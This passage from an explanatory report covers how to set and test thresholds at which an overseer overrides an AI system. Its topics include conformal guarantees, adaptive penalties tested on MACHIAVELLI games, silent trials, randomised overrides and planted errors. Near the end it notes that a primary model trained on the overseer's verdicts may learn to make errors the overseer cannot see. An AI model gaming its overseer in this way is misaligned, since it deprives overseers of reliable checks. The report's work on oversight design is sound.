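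Language models often abandon right answers when merely questioned, so even a question can do harm. An organisation should therefore count rescues (errors corrected) and regressions (errors introduced) separately for each type of response the overseer can make, since a weak signal may justify a question but do harm if used to justify a veto.

### Guarantees from past cases

Counting by bands gives an estimate of future harm but no guarantee. Conformal risk control provides one by choosing a setting from past cases so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a target. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the standard rule. Score the loss on each of n labelled cases between 0 and 1, and choose the least cautious setting for which

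(total loss on the n cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 accounts for the worst possible outcome on the next case. With a 5% target and 999 labelled cases, the rule accepts a setting that makes at most 49 errors. With 19 cases, the setting must make no errors, and with fewer than 19, no setting can meet the target.

The guarantee holds whatever model produced the decisions, provided new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. It applies on average, across all cases and all the samples the organisation might have drawn, so the error rate for one group of patients can still be much higher.

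The standard rule also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. This is true if caution means sending more cases to a perfect reviewer, but not if the overseer makes mistakes. If the primary in the worked example makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, overriding in the low band cuts the error rate from 10% to 9.2%. Adding the middle band raises it to 9.4%, and adding the high band as well raises it to 10.7%. Angelopoulos notes that the standard guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly when the loss can rise again like this.

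He solves this by measuring how much the loss would change if the organisation added or removed one case when choosing the setting, and loosening the guarantee by that amount. For a fixed list of settings and a loss of any shape, his formula gives an allowance that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases. With four settings, the allowance is 6.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 2.1 for 10,000. To guarantee an error rate no higher than 5% from 10,000 cases, an organisation would have to choose a setting with an error rate of at most 2.9% on those cases. With only 1,000 cases, it couldn't use this method to guarantee 5%.

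This version also needs one setting that never causes a loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) requires only that the last setting on the list meet the target on average. Its guarantee weakens as the list of settings gets longer, unless the number of labelled cases grows too. This effect is small in Angelopoulos's formula, where going from four settings to 31 raises the allowance for 10,000 cases from 2.1 points to 2.4.

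Angelopoulos gives a separate formula for a confidence threshold that decides which answers to accept. The formula depends on how well confidence ranks the errors. If removing any one of 1,000 past cases would move the threshold by at most five places in the ranking, the allowance for a 10% error target is 0.9 points. If confidence ranks errors poorly, the threshold may move much further and the guarantee becomes weak.

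An organisation can avoid the problem by applying the standard rule only to missed errors, because overriding more often never increases them. It then needs another way to limit regressions, since overriding at every disagreement would also meet the target for missed errors.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

Guarantees based on past cases lapse when conditions change. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the threshold after every action. In their system, a primary model scores each possible action for usefulness, and several weaker models act as overseers and score the same actions for problems such as harm or dishonesty. One of the actions is a safe fallback. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

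usefulness − λ × penalty

The penalty is the sum of how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the fallback, so the fallback has no penalty. If an action is three points more useful than the fallback and has a penalty of six, it goes ahead if λ is below 0.5. Otherwise, the fallback replaces it.

After each action, the system observes the loss, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case, and updates λ:

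λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − target)

The constant η sets the step size. With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel one violation, which matches the target of one violation in ten actions.

Adding up the updates over T actions shows why the rule works:

average loss = target + [λ(T) − λ(0)] / (ηT)

The average approaches the target or falls below it, unless λ keeps rising. The safe fallback prevents that. Once λ is high enough, the system always chooses the fallback, which causes no loss, so λ comes down again. If λ_safe is the level at which this happens,

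average loss ≤ target + [(λ_safe − λ(0)) / η + 1] / T

This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent has chosen to cause trouble, but it is loose at first. If λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 1 and η is 0.1, the bound allows the average to exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points over 100 actions and 1.1 points over 1,000.

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the primary, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 were the overseers. The fallback was whichever available action had the fewest violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

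| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed within about three percentage points of each target, much closer than the bound requires after so few steps. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a target of 15% cut violations by about two-fifths with no loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target cut violations by three-fifths but also reduced reward by a fifth.

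The games were nearly ideal conditions for the rule. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which actions were violations, and those judgements were used to choose the fallback, determine the loss after each step and calculate the final score. The results therefore show that the rule keeps detected violations near the target, but they don't show that the judgements were right.

Outside a game, an organisation may learn about a harmful action weeks later or never. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the observed loss average out over time, and that a delay of up to D steps adds at most D/T to the bound. A consistent error remains, so if a judge notices only half of the violations and the target is 5%, the rule can settle at a recorded rate of 5% and a true rate of 10%.

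The fallback must also be as harmless as the rule assumes. Doing nothing is a safe fallback for an agent about to delete files, but not for software that doses a patient in intensive care. If the fallback causes losses above the target, λ can keep rising without lowering the average loss.

The rule treats the target as an allowance, so it becomes more permissive after a quiet period. Overman and Bayati simulated an agent crossing a grid of wildlife, which is dense in summer and sparse in winter. In example runs of 70 steps each, an agent with a fixed λ caused 88 units of harm in summer and 19 in winter. One that adjusted λ caused 61 in summer and 55 in winter. It explored nearly twice as many squares in winter, but its total harm was slightly higher. Because the rule loosens after quiet periods, it is also a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. With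 η = 0.1 and a target of 1%, λ falls by 0.5 over 500 harmless actions, and the next action could wipe a database.

### Deliberately high bars

Some overseers intervene only when they are nearly certain. In a yes-or-no decision with no other downsides to consider, overriding only when the decision is at least 90% likely to be wrong makes sense if overriding a correct decision is nine times as bad as leaving a wrong one in place. That can't explain the high threshold in the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), because a crash is far worse than an unnecessary climb.

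Auto GCAS compares a fighter jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs steeply and then returns control. It saved a student who had passed out in a tight turn, after the F-16 had fallen from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds.

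The system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that took over whenever the ground was close would make such missions impossible. The system can wait because its evidence improves as the aircraft descends, and waiting does almost no harm until the last moment when recovery is still possible. By then, a pilot who meant to pull up would usually have done so.

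Putting "do no harm" first also limits what the system does when its information is doubtful. According to the FAA VAIL Project, such a system may switch itself off if it can't verify its orientation sensor readings, since it might otherwise fly the aircraft into the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither count measures how often the system took over unnecessarily. According to Shapiro, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in flight tests that ended in 2010.

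Football and the courts set a high bar for a different reason. The overseer may be no better placed to judge than the primary. A video assistant referee can recommend changing a goal, penalty or red-card decision only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious missed incident. Whether a tackle was careless is a matter of judgement, and a second official watching it on a screen may judge it no better than the referee did. Offside is mostly a matter of measurement, which video does much better than the eye, so officials correct offside decisions even when the margin is very small.

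US federal appeal courts make a similar distinction. They set aside a trial judge's findings of fact only if these are "clearly erroneous", not merely because they would have weighed the evidence differently. The trial judge heard the witnesses, while the appeal judges usually have only a written record. They decide questions of law afresh, because they have no such disadvantage there.

Both arrangements accept that some errors will stand. If a video referee is 60% sure that a penalty decision was wrong and her judgement is well calibrated, changing it would be right more often than not. Letting the decision stand makes sense only if a mistaken correction is worse than a missed one, if stopping the game is itself harmful, or if video referees tend to be overconfident. An organisation that adopts a "clear error" standard for its own overseers should know which of these reasons applies, and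 it can use the counts by confidence band to check the last one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law requires that people be able to override a high-risk AI system but does not specify when they should. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the European Commission's current text, a provider must enable the people overseeing the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to override or halt it, understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

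The article requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it sets no level of confidence, error rate or cost ratio at which anyone must override. Its only numerical requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

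These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

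Technical standards could make the duty more specific, and the law presumes that a system that conforms to them complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. For now, providers and the organisations that use their systems have to choose their own override thresholds.

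## How should an override threshold be tested?

An organisation that sets an override threshold from past disagreements must find out whether the overseer or the primary system was right in each one. Overrides can make this impossible. If an overseer blocks a payment as fraudulent, the payment never happens, so nobody learns whether it was legitimate.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). Stripe, which processes online payments, similarly warns merchants that they can't know which blocked payments would have been fraudulent. According to the summary of a Stripe talk at the conference PyData, a later model trained only on payments that went through has too few examples of fraud and can "forget" how to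 detect it.

Outcomes are often missing for only one kind of override. If an overseer grants a loan that the primary refused, testers can see whether the borrower repays. But if it refuses a loan that the primary granted, they can't observe whether the borrower would have repaid. An overseer that only blocks decisions can therefore appear never to overturn a correct one, even if it has overturned many.

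Sometimes the organisation can still find out the outcome, for example by checking a rejected answer to a mathematics problem later or running a rejected program in an isolated copy of the system. Otherwise it needs one of the following remedies.

### Running the overseer silently

In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the overseer only records the changes it would make. Hospitals test diagnostic AI this way. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, for example, clinicians could not see the AI's output, and the researchers reviewed it afterwards.

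Such a trial can expose a failure before it does harm. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. When researchers ran it on new patients, its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model had an AUROC of 0.85–0.91 on two further sets of patients.

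The value of a silent trial depends on how well it records the correct answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer reported checking the AI's output against the true diagnosis in the clinic where it ran.

Silent running also leaves some outcomes unobserved. If the primary refuses a loan that the overseer would grant, no one learns whether the borrower would have repaid it. Errors that the overseer would have corrected still take effect, and the trial can't show how the primary or its users would react to real overrides.

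### Randomising some overrides

Once the overseer can override decisions, the organisation can test the threshold by letting a random share of the disputed decisions stand. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how adding randomness to a live system like Stripe's makes it possible to evaluate the current model correctly and collect unbiased training data. Suppose an overseer wants to block 10,000 payments, the company lets a random 500 through, and 150 prove fraudulent. About 30% of the 10,000 were therefore fraudulent, with a 95% confidence interval of 26–34%. The other 70% or so were honest, so blocking them would be a regression. The drawback is that the test lets through 150 frauds the overseer would have blocked.

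The organisation can limit the harm from randomising by randomising only doubtful cases. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) describes this method, which replaces the single threshold with two. The overseer always overrides above the upper threshold, never overrides below the lower one, and overrides at random in between.

An organisation could avoid randomising altogether by comparing cases on either side of a single threshold, but *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) warns that the resulting estimates are typically very noisy. A simple model shows how much randomising helps. Suppose the overseer's evidence scores are spread evenly around the threshold, outcomes change in a straight line with the score, and an override has the same effect at every score. If the organisation randomises a share s of cases, centred on the threshold, it needs

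1 / [1 − ¾(1 − s²)²]

times as many cases as it would if it randomised all of them.

| Share of cases randomised | Cases needed, relative to randomising all |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.2 |
| 35% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| All | 1.0 |

A wider band of randomized cases gives more information but leaves to chance more cases that the overseer could have judged. The results apply best to cases inside the band. Whether an AI agent may delete a customer's database should not be decided at random, so the most dangerous overrides need a different test.

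### Comparing reviewers

When cases reach reviewers almost at random, as they reached the judges in the bail study, comparing strict and lenient reviewers can partly substitute for an experiment. Suppose that out of every 1,000 actions by an AI agent, a lenient reviewer blocks 100 and lets 30 harmful ones through, while a strict reviewer blocks 200 and lets 22 harmful ones through. The strict reviewer's extra 100 blocks stopped eight harmful actions, so about 92 of them were regressions.

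This calculation assumes that the strict reviewer would block everything the lenient one would. It gives no information about the 100 actions that both would block.

An organisation can also randomise whether one party's advice reaches the other. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half or so of 1,891 cases. They counted two errors: releasing someone without cash bail who then misbehaved, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved anyway. Nobody can observe the second error. But because of the randomisation, the share of defendants who would behave if released without bail is the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when we compare them:

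change in error rate = change in (released and misbehaved) − change in (released and behaved)

Suppose advice raises the share of all people who are released and misbehave from 14% to 15%, and the share who are released and behave from 58% to 60%. Wrong releases rise by one percentage point and wrong detentions fall by two, so errors fall by one point overall. Both shares are observable, so the change in errors can be calculated without knowing how many people in total would misbehave or behave if released.

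In Dane County, the recommendations brought judges' decisions 5.6 points closer to the algorithm's but did not significantly change the error rate. The algorithm would have released some people whom judges had not, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put upper and lower limits on how well it would have performed alone. Even so, it did significantly worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it demanded cash bail too often. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier bail study, in which most judges did worse than that study's algorithm, because the earlier study compared them at equal release rates, which removed the effect of harshness.

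Old records can't always replace an experiment. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers cases where decision-makers saw something that nobody recorded, such as a defendant's manner in court. In those cases, the data may support only a range of possible answers.

### Planting known errors

An organisation that plants an error knows the right answer in advance, so it can judge the overseer's decision even if the outcome is never observed. Anthropic used this method when it inserted one dangerous command into each tester's coding session.

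A test that uses only planted errors measures how often the overseer misses an error. An overseer that rejected everything would score perfectly, so the test also needs correct decisions that look suspicious. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers may behave differently if they know that some cases are fake. To check for this, the organisation can compare how often the overseer catches planted errors with how often it catches real ones found by a random audit.

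### Choosing on one data set and testing on another

A threshold can succeed on one set of cases by luck. In a side experiment, Ma and Zhang had a stronger model choose among the five most common answers from a weaker one. At one threshold, this raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on the test questions but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development questions.

The organisation should therefore freeze its threshold before testing it on new cases, as Chatrath and colleagues did with patients' records. The lower confidence limit should meet the target, not just the average. One of their systems, GLM-5.2, reached 76.2% with human review against a target of 76%, but it failed because its lower confidence limit was 72.5%. If a threshold fails, the adjusted threshold should be tested on another set of new cases, because retesting on the same ones would give it a second chance to pass by luck.

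Related cases belong on the same side of the split. If one patient's records appear in both halves, the test partly measures how well the threshold fits that patient.

### How many overrides are enough?

Suppose an overseer makes n overrides and none of them is a regression. If the true regression rate among overrides were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

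r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 59 independent overrides is a regression, that shows only that the regression rate is below about one in 20 (4.95%, at 95% confidence). Each regression raises the number of overrides needed to show the same limit.

| Regressions observed | Overrides needed to show a rate below 5% | Overrides needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
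| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The formula assumes that overrides are independent. In another of Ma and Zhang's tests, on graduate-level science questions, all 13 overrides were rescues. If each override involved a different question, the regression rate could be as high as 21%. But the model attempted each question several times, so some of the 13 overrides may involve the same question. If they covered only five questions, and repeats always gave the same result, the regression rate could be as high as 45%.

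Showing a benefit takes more cases than ruling out frequent harm. Suppose that, of the overrides that fix or introduce an error, 60% are rescues and 40% are regressions. An organisation would need about 194 of these overrides to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that rescues outnumber regressions. If the overseer overrides 2% of cases, collecting that many would take about 9,700 cases.

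Unanimous panels are the hardest to test. If a panel is unanimous in 60% of cases and the overseer overrides 0.5% of those, the organisation needs 11,800 unanimous cases, or about 19,700 cases in all, to collect 59 such overrides. Rescues are even rarer. If unanimous answers are right 99.5% of the time, as they were for Liu's panel on competition mathematics, 1,000 unanimous answers contain about five errors, so even a perfect overseer could make only about five rescues.

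Pooling these overrides with those of split votes would hide the problem, because the split votes would supply nearly all the evidence. A better test is to run the overseer silently over a large archive and establish the right answer only where it disagrees with a unanimous panel. In the example, that takes 59 checks. The organisation can add past cases where the whole panel is known to have been wrong, as long as it reports them separately, since they don't show how common such errors are.

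### What a test report should contain

A reader should be able to work out from the report what would happen at a different threshold or with different costs. That requires:

- the number of rescues, regressions and wrong-to-wrong changes, and the override rate, for each band of confidence and each level of agreement
- the number of distinct cases behind each figure
- the accuracy of the primary alone, the overseer alone and the pair, on the same cases
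- the results at several thresholds, including those the organisation rejected
- the treatment of unusable outputs, such as missing answers and crashed programs

The last item can change the results considerably. Ma and Zhang's main rule counted agreement out of eight attempts, so an attempt that gave no answer counted against an override. An earlier version counted agreement only among usable answers and required at least six of them. Six matching answers and two failures would be unanimous under the earlier rule but only six out of eight under the main one. When the original vote was wrong and all eight programs had to agree, there were too few usable outputs in 67% of cases. A reader who saw only the low override rate might think the programs had disagreed.

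Dropping unusable cases is worse, because they are rarely a random sample. In the debate between code judges, the pieces of code that dropped out were harder than those that stayed. Chatrath and colleagues kept all 12,000 of their runs and assigned zero confidence to the eight that had no stated confidence, which sent those eight to human review first.

The report should also show how much the result depends on assumptions. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers were 90% accurate, then calculated how far that accuracy could fall before each threshold failed. It could fall to 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only to 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Anyone who deployed the second system would need to measure their reviewers' accuracy first.

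### How overrides change the primary

All of these tests could still mislead if the primary behaves differently once an overseer can overrule it. Tennis provides unusually clear evidence that this happens. From 2006, players at many professional tournaments could challenge a line call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, confirmed or overturned it. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, 2024) could therefore identify umpires' errors with and without review, and no outcomes were missing.

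The study compared 109 tennis matches without review and 589 with it. With review, umpires called close balls "in" more often. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

The rules give umpires a reason to prefer wrongly calling a ball "in" to wrongly calling it "out". If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point is over. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, umpires' close calls in the same match also shifted away from the type of error it had just exposed.

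Almog and colleagues calculated what a test on old calls would have predicted. The table shows errors per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| With review, before corrections | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |
| Prediction from old calls, after corrections | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |

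The prediction uses the old error rates and the share of each type of error that challenges corrected. It understates the benefit of review if both errors are equally bad, but overstates it if a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call. A silent trial has the same weakness, since umpires who never face a reversal have no reason to change how they make calls.

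Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, and the shift is smaller and no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only events observed both with and without review. Umpires showed no sign of becoming careless because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes. Adjusted for differences between matches, their overall error rate within 100 mm was 1.1 points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance.

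Baseball shows how hard it is to isolate such effects. Major League Baseball introduced challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026, and *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that umpires' calls moved towards the automated strike zone. But the league also redefined the zone that year, so either change could be responsible. The system overturned 53.6% of 8,447 challenged calls. That figure isn't the umpires' error rate, because players chose which calls to challenge and left many wrong ones unchallenged.

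### Testing for other changes

An overseer also has to notice when the primary gets worse, which most doctors in the heart-sound experiment failed to do. An organisation can test this by mixing in decisions from an older, weaker version of the primary. The overseer in the earlier table, who is right 90% of the time, should disagree with the primary in 14% of cases when it is 95% accurate and in 26% when it is 80% accurate. If her disagreement rate hardly changes, she is probably following the primary.

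A new version of the primary makes different errors, so old counts of rescues and regressions no longer apply. Chatrath and colleagues would rerun the whole test after any material change to the model, its tools or the kinds of cases it receives. If only the target or the estimated costs change, the organisation can recalculate the threshold from existing results.

An overseer that learned from past mistakes can do worse on new kinds of cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* trained classifiers to spot films whose ratings a program would predict badly. Their AUROC was 0.71 on the training data but 0.61–0.62 on new data. The test set should therefore contain the most recent cases, and a hospital group should test the threshold at each hospital separately.

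To test whether fatigue makes reviewers miss more errors, the organisation can plant errors at the start and end of a shift and check whether the catch rate falls, as it did for Anthropic's testers.

The hardest change to detect comes from training the primary on the overseer's verdicts, because this rewards whatever the overseer accepts, including errors it can't see. If the overseer's objections fall from 10% of decisions to 2%, the primary may have improved, or it may have learned to make errors that the overseer misses. A second overseer not used in the training can help show which happened. If it still finds errors in 8% of decisions, most of the apparent improvement is false.

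### A test plan

Suppose a software company has five AI models vote on proposed code changes. An overseer model from another developer writes eight test programs for each change the panel accepts, and can block the change if enough of them find a fault. The company considers letting a faulty change through ten times as bad as blocking a sound one, so overriding the panel is worthwhile if more than one in 11 blocked changes is faulty. All the figures are illustrative.

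1. Before seeing any results, the company records the cost ratio, the candidate thresholds (five, six, seven or eight programs that find a fault) and the rule that a crashed program counts as no evidence.
2. The overseer runs silently on 20,000 accepted changes, which the company divides at random into two halves, keeping each project's changes together. Engineers inspect every change that the overseer would block, mixed with 300 others so that they can't tell which is which. The overseer also judges a sample of changes that the panel rejected, to show how it would do alone.
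3. On the first half, the company chooses a separate threshold for 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 votes.
4. On the second half, each threshold passes only if the company can be 95% confident that more than one override in 11 is a rescue. Eight rescues in 40 overrides would pass, because the lower limit is about 10%. Four in 40 would not.
5. The overseer starts blocking changes. When a change only just reaches the threshold, the company releases it anyway in one case out of ten, chosen at random, to a few users and with a way to undo it. It excludes changes that affect security or could delete data.
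6. Each month, the company plants 30 faulty changes and 30 sound but unusual ones.

The company also decides in advance when to change or withdraw the threshold. There is little evidence on how hospitals do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI used in medicine, found few direct accounts of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

| What happens | What the company does |
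|---|---|
| The estimated cost ratio changes | It recalculates the thresholds from existing counts and tests them on new cases |
| A panel model or the overseer changes version | The overseer returns to silent running until it passes again |
| The override rate doubles or halves for two months in a row | Engineers inspect 50 recent overrides |
| Rescues fall below one in 11 for a vote level, over the latest 100 overrides with known outcomes | The overseer may only flag changes at that level |
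| The overseer misses more than ten of the 30 planted faults, or blocks more than ten of the 30 sound changes, for two months in a row | An engineer decides all disputed changes |
| The panel's developers train it on the overseer's verdicts | The company tests a different overseer |

Waiting for a second consecutive month prevents many needless alarms. A monthly check with a 5% false alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years, but false alarms two months in a row in fewer than 3%. The company shouldn't wait if a single override does serious damage.

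An overseer that loses the power to block should keep recording its verdicts silently, so that the company has the evidence it needs to decide whether to restore that power.
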